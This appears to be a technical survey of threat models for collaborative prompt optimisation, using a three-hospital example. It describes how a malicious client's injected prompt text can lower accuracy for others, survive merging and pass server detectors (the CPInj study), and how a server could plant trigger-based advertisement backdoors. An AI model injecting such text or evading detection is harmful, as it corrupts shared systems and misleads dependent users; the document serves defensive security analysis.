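# Threat models for collaborative prompt optimisation: who is trusted, and where defences act

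## How several parties learn one prompt together

Collaborative prompt optimisation, also known as federated prompt optimisation, lets several parties improve one shared prompt for a large language model (LLM) without sharing their data. The prompt is the standing instruction sent to the model with every question, for example a request to reason step by step and finish with a number. Its wording matters a good deal. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) raised one model's score on a counting task from 77.8% to 91.9% by changing only the prompt.

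Finding good wording for a prompt requires examples with known answers, and the organisations that hold the best examples, such as hospitals, often cannot share them. In collaborative prompt optimisation, they share edited prompts instead. Each participant, or client, uses its own examples to edit the prompt and uploads the result, called its local prompt. A server merges the local prompts into a global prompt and sends it back to every client. Many clients do not run a language model themselves, so they rely on an LLM provider, the company or host that runs the model.

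In this arrangement, text that one client writes can end up among the instructions that every other client's model follows. How much harm a dishonest party can do, and where a defence can stop it, depends on which of the other parties are honest.

### Federated learning, the numerical ancestor

The idea comes from federated learning, in which many clients train one model by exchanging information about the training and not the data. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a simple version. The server sends every client the model's current weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each client runs the model on a batch of its own data and computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight went up slightly. The server then averages the gradients from all K clients and moves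 the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / K

Here the g terms are the clients' gradients, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The server sends out the new weights and the next round begins.

Neither step carries over directly to prompts. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, but a client that rents a commercial model can only send it text and receive text back. Prompts written in prose also can't be averaged the way numbers can.

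### One step of TextGrad

TextGrad gets around the first obstacle by replacing the numerical gradient with a textual gradient, which is a language model's written feedback on how a prompt should change.

Suppose three hospitals want a prompt for answering yes-or-no questions about medication from a patient's notes. They start with a simple instruction to answer the question using the notes and put "yes" or "no" on the last line. Hospital A treats many people with kidney disease. One of its examples is a question about whether a patient may start metformin, a diabetes drug that is unsuitable for people with severe kidney disease. The patient's notes record severe kidney disease, so the correct answer is no.

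For a single question, one TextGrad step takes five calls to a language model:

1. The model receives the prompt, the question and the notes, and answers. Suppose it answers yes, because the proposed dose is in the normal range.
2. A model compares this answer with the correct one and writes an evaluation: the answer is wrong.
3. A model receives the answer and the evaluation, and writes feedback on the answer. It looked at the dose and ignored the kidney results.
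4. A model receives the prompt, the answer and that feedback, and explains how the prompt should change. It ought to ask for a check of kidney function.
5. A model rewrites the prompt to take the criticism into account.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write this in calculus notation. The feedback in call 3 is ∂Evaluation/∂Answer, the feedback in call 4 is ∂Evaluation/∂Prompt, and passing criticism backwards from one to the other corresponds to the chain rule. They call the rewriting in call 5 "textual gradient descent". Each symbol stands for a request to a language model, and nothing is actually differentiated.

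In practice a client combines the criticisms from several questions at a time, so that the new prompt is not fitted to a single question. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used batches of three questions over 12 iterations, with GPT-4o writing the criticism and the weaker GPT-3.5 answering. After every iteration they tested the new prompt on a separate validation set and adopted it only if it scored better. The resulting prompt for counting tasks told the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and check the total. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and from 76.7% to 79.8% on word sorting.

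The validation check is needed because a rewritten prompt can easily be worse than the old one. A small enough gradient-descent step reduces the error on the batch that produced it, but a rewrite based on written criticism may not. Melcer, Chen and colleagues found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) that these methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain their behaviour. It therefore seems safer to treat "textual gradient" as the name of a procedure (criticise, rewrite, test) than to expect results about numerical training to hold for it.

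Other procedures could be used instead. GEPA, a newer single-party optimiser, keeps a pool of candidate prompts that each do best on at least one validation example, and combines parts of them into new candidates. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) applies GEPA to detecting errors in medical notes.

### A full round

In *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) put TextGrad inside a federated loop and called the result FedTextGrad. A round works as follows for the three hospitals.

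The server broadcasts the current global prompt. It may pick a random subset of clients for each round, but with only three it would normally use them all. Each hospital splits its examples into batches and runs TextGrad steps on them. After each step, the hospital itself tests the rewritten prompt on the same batch and keeps the rewrite only if performance has not dropped. With a batch of three questions, this test is easy to pass, since the rewrite only has to get as many right as the previous prompt did.

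By the end of the local work, Hospital A's prompt has gained an instruction to check kidney function before approving a drug. Hospital B treats children, so its prompt now includes an instruction to calculate a child's dose from body weight. Hospital C receives laboratory results in two systems of units, so its prompt includes an instruction to convert them before any comparison. All three upload their prompts to the server, which merges them and broadcasts the merged prompt to start the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the last global prompt is the final output.

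The server receives only the edited prompts. Questions, notes, answers and criticism stay with the hospital, although a hospital that rents its model also sends them to the LLM provider. In *FedEHR-Agents* (2026), a similar medical system, hospitals use TextGrad to refine prompts for modelling electronic health records. They upload each prompt with structured evidence from their local runs, but keep patient records and generated code local. The server returns a short global "meta-prompt" to guide the next round.

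With a strong model on an easy task, the federated version is only slightly less accurate than pooling everyone's data. Chen and colleagues measured 0.99 for GPT-4 on object counting with pooled data and 0.98 with three clients. Smaller models such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B lost more accuracy. On harder reasoning tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell clearly, from 0.53 to 0.40 on spatial problems, from 0.37 to 0.30 on puzzles about who is lying, and from 0.33 to 0.27 on logic-grid puzzles. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 0.46 to 0.50, but a difference of that size deserves little weight because Chen and colleagues report the best accuracy that each method reached.

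Accuracy also depends on how many local steps each client takes between merges. When three clients each had a different task and the batch size was three, accuracy was 0.78 with three local steps, 0.86 with five and 0.83 with ten. Too few steps leave a client's own data underused, and too many let the local prompts drift apart. Accuracy fell sharply when Chen and colleagues divided one dataset among more clients. They attribute the fall to misaligned updates, but each client also had fewer examples, which could explain some of it.

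*CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) ran FedTextGrad on later models as the baseline for a study of attacks. Its standard set-up has three clients, three rounds and four local steps per round. Without an attack, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, was 71% for GPT-4o, 72% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 81% for Qwen3-32B. On the mathematics part of the LiveBench benchmark, the same models scored 33%, 71% and 67%. More rounds made little difference for GPT-4o-mini, which reached 75% on PubMedQA after three rounds and 77% after either five or ten. *CPInj* reports no score for the unoptimised prompt alongside these figures, so they are useful for measuring the damage from an attack but are little evidence of how much collaboration improves accuracy. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, and the performance lost by federating may well be different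 for them.

### Three ways to merge text

The merge is where FedTextGrad departs furthest from numerical federated learning, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing it.

Concatenation puts the local prompts one after another. The hospitals' merged prompt would repeat the opening instruction three times and contain all three additions in full. Because nothing gets lost, concatenation scored higher than summarisation. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.69 on multistep arithmetic, against 0.55 for summarisation. The gap was much smaller on object counting (0.90 against 0.88) and on GSM8K (0.94 against 0.92).

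A merged prompt gets longer as the number of clients grows, and it can also grow from round to round because each client starts from the previous merged prompt. Suppose that the first prompt has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and that no client shortens what it receives. With three clients, the global prompt has at least 300 tokens after one round, 900 after two and 8,100 after four. Chen and colleagues compare the growth of merged prompts with GPT-4's limit of 8,192 tokens, beyond which the provider rejects the request. Many later models accept far longer inputs, but the prompt is sent with every question, so every client pays for the extra length each time it uses the model.

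In summarisation, the server prompts a language model to merge all the local prompts into one coherent prompt, preserve all the information and leave the final formatting instruction where it is. For the hospitals, the result might be a short instruction to check kidney function, body weight and units before answering, with no mention that body weight matters particularly for children's doses. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker scores to this kind of compression, which leaves a dense text without the context that made the advice usable. Summarisation also requires an extra model call in each round, and the content of the global prompt depends on how a language model interprets text that clients wrote, which becomes important if a client is hostile.

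The third method, summarisation with uniform information density (UID), tries to repair the compression. It rests on a hypothesis about human language, that communication works best when information is spread evenly through a text. The measure of information is surprisal. For a word w that follows a context C,

surprisal = −log₂ P(w | C)

so a word to which a language model gives a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. The lower the variance of surprisal across a text, the more even the text. None of this arithmetic enters the merge itself, however. The server sends the same request as for plain summarisation, with one added sentence asking the model to apply the principles of uniform information density.

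The gains are modest. With three clients working on different tasks, accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.75, from 0.78 to 0.79 and from 0.72 to 0.74 at three batch sizes, with reported spreads of 0.02 to 0.03 around each figure. Chen and colleagues also found that the mean and maximum surprisal of the two kinds of summary were nearly identical, and took this as a sign that the UID version loses no additional information. But neither measure captures evenness, so it remains unclear whether the added sentence helps by spreading information more evenly, as its name suggests. A hybrid that concatenated up to 800 tokens and summarised beyond that generally scored below both simple methods.

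### What other systems exchange

*Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) calls it inappropriate for a server to merge text prompts directly. It prefers systems such as PromptFL, in which each client trains a small module that produces a soft prompt. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors that are fed to the model alongside the user's text and need not correspond to any words. The server can then combine numbers, as in ordinary federated learning.

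*FedBPT* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also uses soft prompts but doesn't need access to the model's weights. Each client draws candidate vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, finds which give the lowest error on its data, and shifts the distribution towards them. It then uploads the distribution's centre, shape and step size, along with its local error. The server treats the clients' centres as trial solutions and the errors as their scores, and uses both to update a global distribution. The server therefore relies on each client to report its own error on private data.

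Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FedDTPT*, object that soft prompts are uninterpretable, work only with the model on which they were trained, and cannot be used with commercial services that accept only text. Their clients upload discrete tokens instead. Each client gets replacement tokens from a masked language model (one trained to fill in blanks) and uses the resulting accuracy to guide further changes. The server converts every token into a vector and gives more weight to tokens that resemble those from other clients. It then groups similar tokens and keeps the highest-weighted token from each group. A person can read the resulting prompt, although it may not be grammatical because tokens are picked one at a time. Prompts learned on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and moved to Llama-3.1-8B beat hand-written prompts on six of seven language tasks, as did prompts moved in the other direction.

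In *FedPOB* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), each client has its own list of candidate prompts and treats the choice among them as a bandit problem, a standard model of choosing between options that have done well and options that are still uncertain. For every prompt it tests, a client takes the prompt's embedding u (a vector representing its meaning) and its score s, then adds u·uᵀ to a running matrix and s·u to a running vector. Clients upload the matrix and vector rather than any prompts or soft prompts, and the server adds up everyone's and returns the totals. Each client then uses the totals to pick the best prompt from its own list, so there is no global prompt in the strict sense.

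The form of the clients' uploads determines what a server can inspect and what a client can hide. A person or a detector can check text prompts for suspicious instructions, but an attacker can phrase a harmful instruction as ordinary advice, and the wording can accidentally include private details. Soft prompts are vectors that people cannot read, though a server can still measure how far one client's vectors lie from the rest. FedPOB's totals conceal the wording of the prompts, but if an upload covers a single tested prompt with a score above zero, the matrix and vector together determine that prompt's embedding and score exactly. A client begins to obscure these values only when it sums over several prompts.

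### The parts of a threat model

Whether such exposure is a problem depends on who might exploit it. A threat model makes this explicit in four parts. The first is the attacker's goal, such as causing wrong answers for other clients or recovering a patient's details. The second is the attacker's capabilities, which may include controlling one or more clients, reading messages and altering the global prompt. The third is what the attacker has seen of the task, the models and the data, and whether it knows which defence it faces. The fourth is the list of parties assumed to be honest.

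Liao and colleagues give a worked example for text prompts. Their attacker wants the global prompt to lower accuracy for everyone, without the server detecting the attack or honest clients editing it out. The server is trusted, but the attacker controls some of the clients, by default one of three, and can change their local optimisation in any way. It knows the initial task description, can call LLMs and has a sample question with its answer, but it does not see the other clients' data.

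For the hospitals, this would mean that Hospital C uploads a prompt built to mislead the other two, while the server merges the prompts it receives as intended. Changing one part of the threat model can make a defence irrelevant. A filter that the server runs on incoming prompts may catch Hospital C's prompt, but it doesn't protect the hospitals if the server's operator rewrites the global prompt.

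## What each party is trusted to do

Trust in a party can cover three things. Confidentiality means the party does not misuse what it sees, integrity means it computes what it promised to compute, and availability means it does not block the process. A firm that runs the hospitals' server might merge every prompt correctly but read the prompts for commercial advantage. Or it might keep the prompts confidential but go offline for a week.

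In collaborative prompt optimisation, each party has duties of all three kinds:

| Party | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Does not exploit or pass on other clients' wording, which it can read in the global prompt | Edits the prompt on real examples by the agreed procedure and uploads the result | Uploads in time, in a form the server can use |
| Server | Does not search local prompts for private details or pass them on | Selects clients fairly, merges their prompts as agreed and sends everyone the same result | Runs every round and shuts out no honest client |
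| LLM provider | Does not misuse the records, criticism and prompts in the calls it receives | Runs the model that the customer chose and returns its output unaltered | Answers calls without long outages |

The usual labels for a server combine these duties. A trusted server fulfils all of them. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, both honest-but-curious and malicious servers can inspect every message that clients send, but only a malicious server can tamper with the training. An honest-but-curious server can therefore be trusted for integrity but not for confidentiality. In numerical federated learning, such a server needs effort to extract private data from gradients, whereas a server that receives text prompts can read any private data in them directly.

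Availability gets less attention in these labels, but clients can threaten it too. *No Vandalism* (2024), a scheme for protecting federated learning, counts a client's refusal to submit its model as an attack. In *VFEFL* (2025), clients encrypt their models for confidentiality, which gives a malicious client a new way to block a round. It can submit a faulty share of the decryption key so that decryption fails.

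### One record's path through a round

The record for Hospital A's patient with severe kidney disease consists of the patient's notes, the question about metformin and the correct answer. If Hospital A rents its model, the first call sends the provider the notes and the question, along with the current prompt. The second call adds the correct answer. The third and fourth calls, which produce the criticism, contain the model's answer, which may quote the notes. The fifth call contains the prompt and the criticism. Hospital A then tests the rewritten prompt on the same batch, which sends the notes to the provider again. If later local steps draw the same record, the provider receives it again each time.

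After the upload, if the server summarises the prompts, it sends all three to a language model, which may belong to another provider. If it concatenates them instead, Hospitals B and C receive the full wording of Hospital A's prompt. In the next round, B and C send the global prompt to their own providers along with their patients' notes.

| | Hospital A's provider | Server | Server's provider | Hospitals B and C, and their providers |
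|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record | Yes | No | No | No |
| The criticism derived from it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hospital A's local prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server summarises | In full after concatenation, in part after summarisation |
| The global prompt | Yes, from the next round | Yes | Yes, if the server summarises | Yes |

If a hospital or the server runs its model on its own machines, no provider sees that party's calls.

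The table shows where whole documents go, but details from a record can travel further inside a prompt. An instruction to check kidney function reveals nothing about the patient, but if the rewriting model adds a worked example with the patient's age, medication and kidney results, those details reach the server, the other two hospitals and every provider involved. Chen and colleagues warn that adversaries could use the contextual nature of text to uncover private information. They also say that the standard protections fit text badly, since added noise can make a prompt incoherent and computing on encrypted text would require significant advances. Hospital A is best placed to remove such details, because it is the only party besides its provider that can compare the prompt with the record.

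### One provider in three roles

In the trace, the hospitals' providers and the server's provider are separate companies, but they could all be the same one. That company's models would then answer the questions, criticise the prompts and merge them. The company would see every column of the table, including the records of all three hospitals, even though the hospitals had not shared those records with each other.

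An integrity failure would spread in the same way. If someone tampered with the model, it could give wrong answers, write misleading criticism and distort the merged prompt. Hospital A's test of each rewrite offers limited protection because it runs on the same model. Only the correct answer, which the hospital supplies, is independent of the model. For yes-or-no questions, the hospital can compare answers with a few lines of its own code instead of using the provider's model to grade them. An outage would stop all three roles at once.

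Most published experiments do not separate the roles. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B both to answer questions and to improve prompts. Liao and colleagues used one family of models by default for answering, feedback and rewriting, and they also used language models to merge prompts and detect attacks. Using one model makes experiments easier to compare, but it does not show how much a second provider would help.

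Using a separate provider for merging looks like the improvement that exposes the least private data, since that provider would see prompts and never records. Using separate providers for answering and criticism exposes more, because a second company would see answers that may quote patients' notes. It also matters whether the providers run different models, because a prompt that misleads an open-weight model at one company will probably mislead the same model at another, even though the companies have separate logs and outages.

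### What published work assumes

Studies of collaborative text prompts have so far assumed a trusted server. Chen and colleagues describe the FedTextGrad server as a trusted third party and leave attacks by clients to future work. Liao and colleagues also trust the server, but let m of the K clients be malicious. They set no upper limit on m/K, though honest clients are the majority both in their default set-up and in the test with the smallest malicious share, one client in fifteen (6.7%). For soft prompts on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *ShadowFPT* (2026) similarly assumes that malicious clients cannot change the training protocol or the server's merging rule.

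Trusting the server lets researchers measure the damage from clients alone, but the results are no evidence about defences that a dishonest server runs.

Work on privacy more often treats the server as the adversary. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a common division of threats, in which an honest-but-curious server tries to recover clients' data, while malicious clients may steal data and also corrupt the shared model. The paper also discusses actively malicious servers, which other researchers make their main case. *Leveraging Soft Prompts for Privacy Attacks in Federated Prompt Tuning* (Nguyen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents PromptMIA, an attack in which a malicious server violates integrity by altering a shared pool of soft prompts, in order to breach confidentiality by finding out whether a client holds a particular image.

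Clients can also depend on the server's honesty. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) study a server that reconstructs training examples from clients' gradients and uses them to make the merged model insert advertisements whenever a trigger phrase appears. To test whether private data was necessary, they tampered with a medical model using different sets of 200 examples, then had a language model score its answers to ordinary questions out of 10. The score was 7.69 without tampering, 4.67 after tampering using machine-written examples, and 7.47 after tampering using examples from the clients' own data. Access to private data made the tampering much harder to notice.

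Zhu and colleagues call their server "malicious yet protocol-compliant" because it broadcasts and merges as agreed and interferes only with the finished model. It still fails on integrity under the duties in the trust table. Their attack needs gradients, which a FedTextGrad server does not receive. However, a FedTextGrad server can read the local prompts and might use them to imitate the clients' style when it inserts its own instruction.

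Partners in a military coalition trust each other only in part. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers allied nations that train a model together by exchanging weights, where some nations' servers may be compromised. It is a perspective paper with no experiments or formal trust model. It describes four threats: leaks of secret data, disruption, misinformation and free-riding. Leaks are failures of confidentiality, and disruption and misinformation mainly affect integrity. A free rider uses the shared model while withholding its own data. This is best seen as a mild failure of integrity, because the free rider need not reveal or block anything but has not done the work it promised. In the hospital example, Hospital C could free-ride by returning the last global prompt unchanged in every round.

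### Collusion and fake clients

A limit on m/K is useful because honest clients can outweigh malicious ones only if there are enough of them. The limit assumes that the parties don't collude and that each client is a different party. A Sybil attack breaks the second assumption because one party poses as many clients.

If all clients but one collude with the server, they can work out the remaining client's value even when encryption lets the server learn only the total. Suppose that three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 5, which add up to 16. If the second and third clients tell the server their values, it can subtract them from the total to get the first client's 4. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) acknowledges that this works against any practical scheme for securely computing a sum. It sets the case aside as hardly realistic because there are many clients and they are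 geographically spread out, but with three hospitals, only two would have to collude with the server.

*VFEFL* requires at least two honest clients. *No Vandalism* assumes that the server colludes with nobody and tolerates up to t − 1 colluding malicious clients, where t is the number of participants needed to reconstruct a shared secret. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) also rules out collusion by the server in its main threat model, on the grounds that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers, while clients may be anonymous. An appendix allows the server to pool information with all clients but one, provided that they all still follow the protocol.

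With text, Hospitals B and C can do a rough version of the subtraction even without the server's help. If they compare the global prompt with what they uploaded, any advice that neither of them wrote probably came from Hospital A. This inference is uncertain after summarisation, because the merging model may have added or reworded something.

Collusion with the server also undermines the limit on m/K. Suppose that 20 clients take part, that two are malicious, and that the server picks four at random for each round, as FedTextGrad allows. The malicious share of the membership is 10%. An honest draw includes both malicious clients only about 3% of the time:

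4/20 × 3/19 ≈ 0.03

A colluding server can pick both malicious clients every time, so that they write half the prompts in every round. It can also discard honest clients' uploads, or show the malicious clients the honest prompts before they write their own. Malicious clients are still 10% of the membership, but that figure no longer limits the attacker's share of the merged prompts. A limit on malicious clients is therefore reliable only if the server is honest. If the server writes the global prompt itself, the number of malicious clients hardly matters.

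A Sybil attack changes the count without any help from the server. If h honest clients take part and one attacker registers a accounts, the malicious share is

m/K = a / (a + h)

An attacker with one account among 14 honest clients controls 1/15 of the clients, the same share as in the most diluted test by Liao and colleagues. The same attacker can control half by using 14 accounts, or only two accounts if the honest clients are two hospitals. A defence that tolerates only a malicious minority of clients will fail in both of these cases, even though one attacker holds all the malicious accounts.

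The server's operator can create fake clients too. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a malicious server that simulates many of them, or that preferentially selects devices known to be compromised. If every client but one is fake, the operator knows all the other inputs and can do the subtraction alone.

Malicious clients may also collude. In *BadPromptFL* (2025), an attack on soft prompts for models that process images and text, they combine their triggers outside the server's view. Collusion doesn't change m if the threat model already counts all of these clients as malicious, but it can make the attack more effective. Clients from earlier rounds can also pass on what they learned to clients in later ones. A test in which each malicious client works alone may therefore understate the damage at the same m/K.

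### Which assumptions suit which setting

A company that uses its own laptops or shop tablets as clients can reasonably assume that the server is trusted, because the company runs it for its own benefit. The company also issues the devices, so an outsider would struggle to register fake ones. If the danger is a stolen laptop or a disloyal employee, it is plausible that only a small share of clients is malicious. This is much less plausible if the devices all run the same software, because a single flaw could let an attacker take over most of them at once. Employees may still have reason to worry about what the company reads in their prompts.

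Customers' phones are different because the company does not control who owns them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives typical populations of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in a round. Most devices take part only once, if at all, so one malicious phone has little influence. At least 5% of the devices in a round are likely to fail or drop out, so the system cannot count on any particular device being available. The phones' owners have to trust the server to choose participants fairly.

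A hospital consortium has the opposite strengths. The same survey says collaborations between organisations have 2 to 100 clients, each with a known identity, and that most clients take part in every round. Contracts and known identities make fake clients difficult to introduce. The consortium should still count independent organisations instead of accounts, because one hospital group might operate several member sites. Deliberate sabotage by a hospital seems unlikely, but an intruder could take over a hospital's account. In a consortium of three, that account is a third of the membership, so it would be a mistake to assume that only a very small share of clients could be malicious.

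Whether the consortium can trust its server depends largely on who runs it. An outside operator with a contract and a reputation to protect is plausibly honest-but-curious, though Zhu and colleagues' example of an operator working with an advertiser shows a possible motive for tampering. If Hospital A hosts the server, it is both client and server, so the threat model has to include collusion between the two. The hospitals should also check whether they all rent from the same provider, which their agreement with each other may not cover.

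In an open public pool, no fixed limit on m/K is credible, because anyone can register without proving who they are and an attacker can keep adding accounts until it has the share it needs. The organiser can make a limit more credible by verifying identities or charging for each account, but the limit then depends on how reliable the verification is or how much the accounts cost the attacker. Confidentiality between clients is also unrealistic, since anyone who joins receives the global prompt. The server may still be trustworthy if a known organisation runs it, but participants should assume that strangers will read whatever remains in the prompt after the merge.

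## What a malicious client must achieve

Liao and colleagues designed their attack, CPInj (collaborative prompt injection), to find out how much damage a malicious client can do in FedTextGrad when the server is honest.

### The attacker's position and goal

The attacker controls m of the K clients and otherwise needs only the initial task prompt, access to language models, and a sample question with its answer. The sample is easy to obtain, because the attacker can take it from a public dataset or generate it.

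A malicious client cannot see the other clients' data or alter the feedback that their models write during local TextGrad steps. The lack of access to that feedback is a real handicap. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attacked single-party prompt optimisation, using a benchmark of harmful requests. Manipulated feedback raised the attack success rate by up to 48 percentage points and was much more dangerous than hostile queries. The client can manipulate only its own feedback, so it has to influence the others through the prompt it uploads.

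The goal can be written as a minimisation. If p_T is the global prompt after the last round, T, the attacker picks its uploads to

minimise E[ 1{ f(x; p_T) = y } ]

Here x is a question from the task, y is its correct answer, and f(x; p_T) is the model's answer under the final prompt. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expectation is the accuracy over all questions of this kind. An experiment can only estimate this accuracy from a test set.

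Researchers in numerical federated learning call this an untargeted attack. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, distinguish it from targeted attacks, which aim at particular inputs, and from backdoors, which aim at inputs with a certain property or trigger. They consider untargeted attacks especially relevant to working systems because such attacks can affect many clients and go unnoticed for a long time. That seems right for prompts too. If the three hospitals' shared prompt reaches 51% when it could have reached 71%, the hospitals may conclude that the questions are hard.

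### Three conditions at once

Ordinary prompt injection succeeds once a model gives a response that serves the attacker. Liao and colleagues argue that an attack in the collaborative setting fails unless the injected text does harm, survives both merging and later honest edits, and passes the server's checks.

Suppose Hospital C wants the other two hospitals' models to give wrong answers about medication. A server that screens incoming prompts would probably drop a blatant instruction to do so. A harmful instruction that looks like minor advice might pass the screening but then disappear when the server's model condenses three prompts into one. If it survives the merge, Hospitals A and B start their next local steps from a prompt that contains it. Their models then get questions wrong, and the rewriting model, given criticism that describes the errors, may remove the instruction that caused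 them.

The three conditions also conflict. The more errors an instruction causes, the more criticism it attracts from honest clients. A detector is more likely to flag wording that a merging model will treat as essential, but the merging model is more likely to drop wording that blends in. An attacker therefore cannot simply make the text as harmful as possible. In CPInj, a language model rewrites the malicious prompt to meet objectives from all three groups, using the same criticise-and-rewrite procedure that honest clients use to improve their prompts.

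How long the attacker's text must persist depends on when the attacker can act. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the malicious client took part in every round, including the last, and the tested prompt came from the server's final merge. Text uploaded in the last round therefore had to survive one merge but no edits by honest clients. A stricter test of persistence would remove the malicious client after the first round and let the honest clients continue.

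### How far accuracy fell

The main experiments used three clients, one of them malicious, with three rounds and merging by summarisation. They covered three models and five benchmarks. Besides PubMedQA and the mathematics part of LiveBench, these were competition mathematics (AIME), problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum (AoPS), and logical inference from stated premises (FOLIO). With no defence at the server, Liao and colleagues measured these accuracies, in per cent, without and with the attack:

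| Model | AIME | AoPS | LiveBench | FOLIO | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 → 64 | 45 → 21 | 33 → 18 | 77 → 51 | 71 → 51 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82 → 44 | 47 → 41 | 71 → 55 | 77 → 59 | 72 → 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79 → 75 | 44 → 26 | 67 → 42 | 71 → 65 | 81 → 18 |

Accuracy fell in all 15 cases, by an average of 22 points, but the drops varied widely. On AIME, GPT-4o lost 3 points and Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 38, even though Gemini scored higher without an attack.

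The most striking results are the PubMedQA scores of 17% and 18% for Gemini and Qwen, because random guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and maybe) would get about a third right. A model that was only confused by its instructions would not normally do so badly. The attacked prompt either led the models away from answers they could have got right or led them to favour an answer that is rarely correct, such as "maybe".

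### How much could be chance

The test sets appear to contain 100 questions each, since every accuracy is a whole percentage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 61% to 79%.

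Comparing two accuracies adds their uncertainties together:

SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

For GPT-4o on AIME, the measured fall is 3 points and the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. With this method, a 3-point fall would need about 1,900 questions to be statistically significant. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o's fall of 20 points has an interval from about 7 to 33 points, so the attack very probably did damage, but the amount is uncertain. The falls of 55 and 63 points for the other two models are around ten times their standard errors.

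By this calculation, chance in the choice of questions would not easily explain the falls in 11 of the 15 cases. The other four cases are GPT-4o and Qwen on AIME, Gemini on AoPS, and Qwen on FOLIO.

A paired comparison would be more precise. Miller recommends it whenever two systems answer the same questions, because some questions are hard for both and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the clean and attacked results had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error for GPT-4o on AIME would fall from 6.7 to 4.8 points, which is still larger than a 3-point difference.

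For small tests, intervals from the usual formula also contain the true accuracy slightly less often than they should. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0% and 100%. For Gemini's 17% on PubMedQA, the Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 26%, so the score is still below chance.

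None of these calculations accounts for randomness in the optimisation. A second run with the same clients would produce different criticism, edits and a different global prompt, which might preserve the injected instruction more or less faithfully. Measuring how often the attack succeeds in producing such a prompt requires running the whole collaboration several times, because testing one final prompt on more questions only measures that prompt more precisely. Liao and colleagues report their main results as single accuracies, with no spread across runs.

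### Why the attack success rate tells a different story

Alongside accuracy, Liao and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR). They take the questions that the model answers correctly with the original task prompt, before any optimisation, and count how many it gets wrong with the final prompt:

ASR = (right with the original prompt, wrong with the final one) / (right with the original prompt)

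For GPT-4o on PubMedQA, the ASR was 21.31%. On a test of up to 100 questions, only 13/61 rounds to that figure. The original prompt must therefore have got 61 questions right, of which the attacked prompt lost 13 and kept 48. Since its accuracy was 51%, it must also have gained 3 questions that the original prompt got wrong. In general,

accuracy = Z × (1 − ASR) + G

where Z is the accuracy of the original prompt, and G is the share of all questions that only the final prompt gets right.

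Attacks with similar ASRs can have very different effects on accuracy, for two reasons. ASR ignores G, so it doesn't count questions that the final prompt newly gets right. It also compares the attacked prompt with the original one, whereas the fall in accuracy is measured against the prompt that an honest collaboration would have produced. On AoPS with GPT-4o, CPInj had an ASR of 23.81% and cut accuracy from 45% to 21%. A rival attack, QueryGCG, had a slightly higher ASR of 25.00% but left accuracy at 45%.

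The same arithmetic helps to show whether the clients would have been better off not collaborating. On PubMedQA, the original prompt scored 61% with GPT-4o and 71% with each of the other two models. After the attack, the scores were 51%, 17% and 18%, so the hospitals would have done better to keep their first prompt, at least with Gemini or Qwen. On AoPS with GPT-4o, the original and attacked prompts both scored 21%, so the attack seems to have cancelled the benefit of collaborating without pushing accuracy below its starting point.

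An ASR of a few per cent is no evidence of a successful attack, because there is no figure for a clean run to compare it with. Optimisation without an attacker also turns some right answers into wrong ones, since a new prompt changes how the model approaches each question and its answers vary anyway. With Gemini on PubMedQA, QueryGCG had an ASR of 6.85% even though accuracy rose from 72% to 81%.

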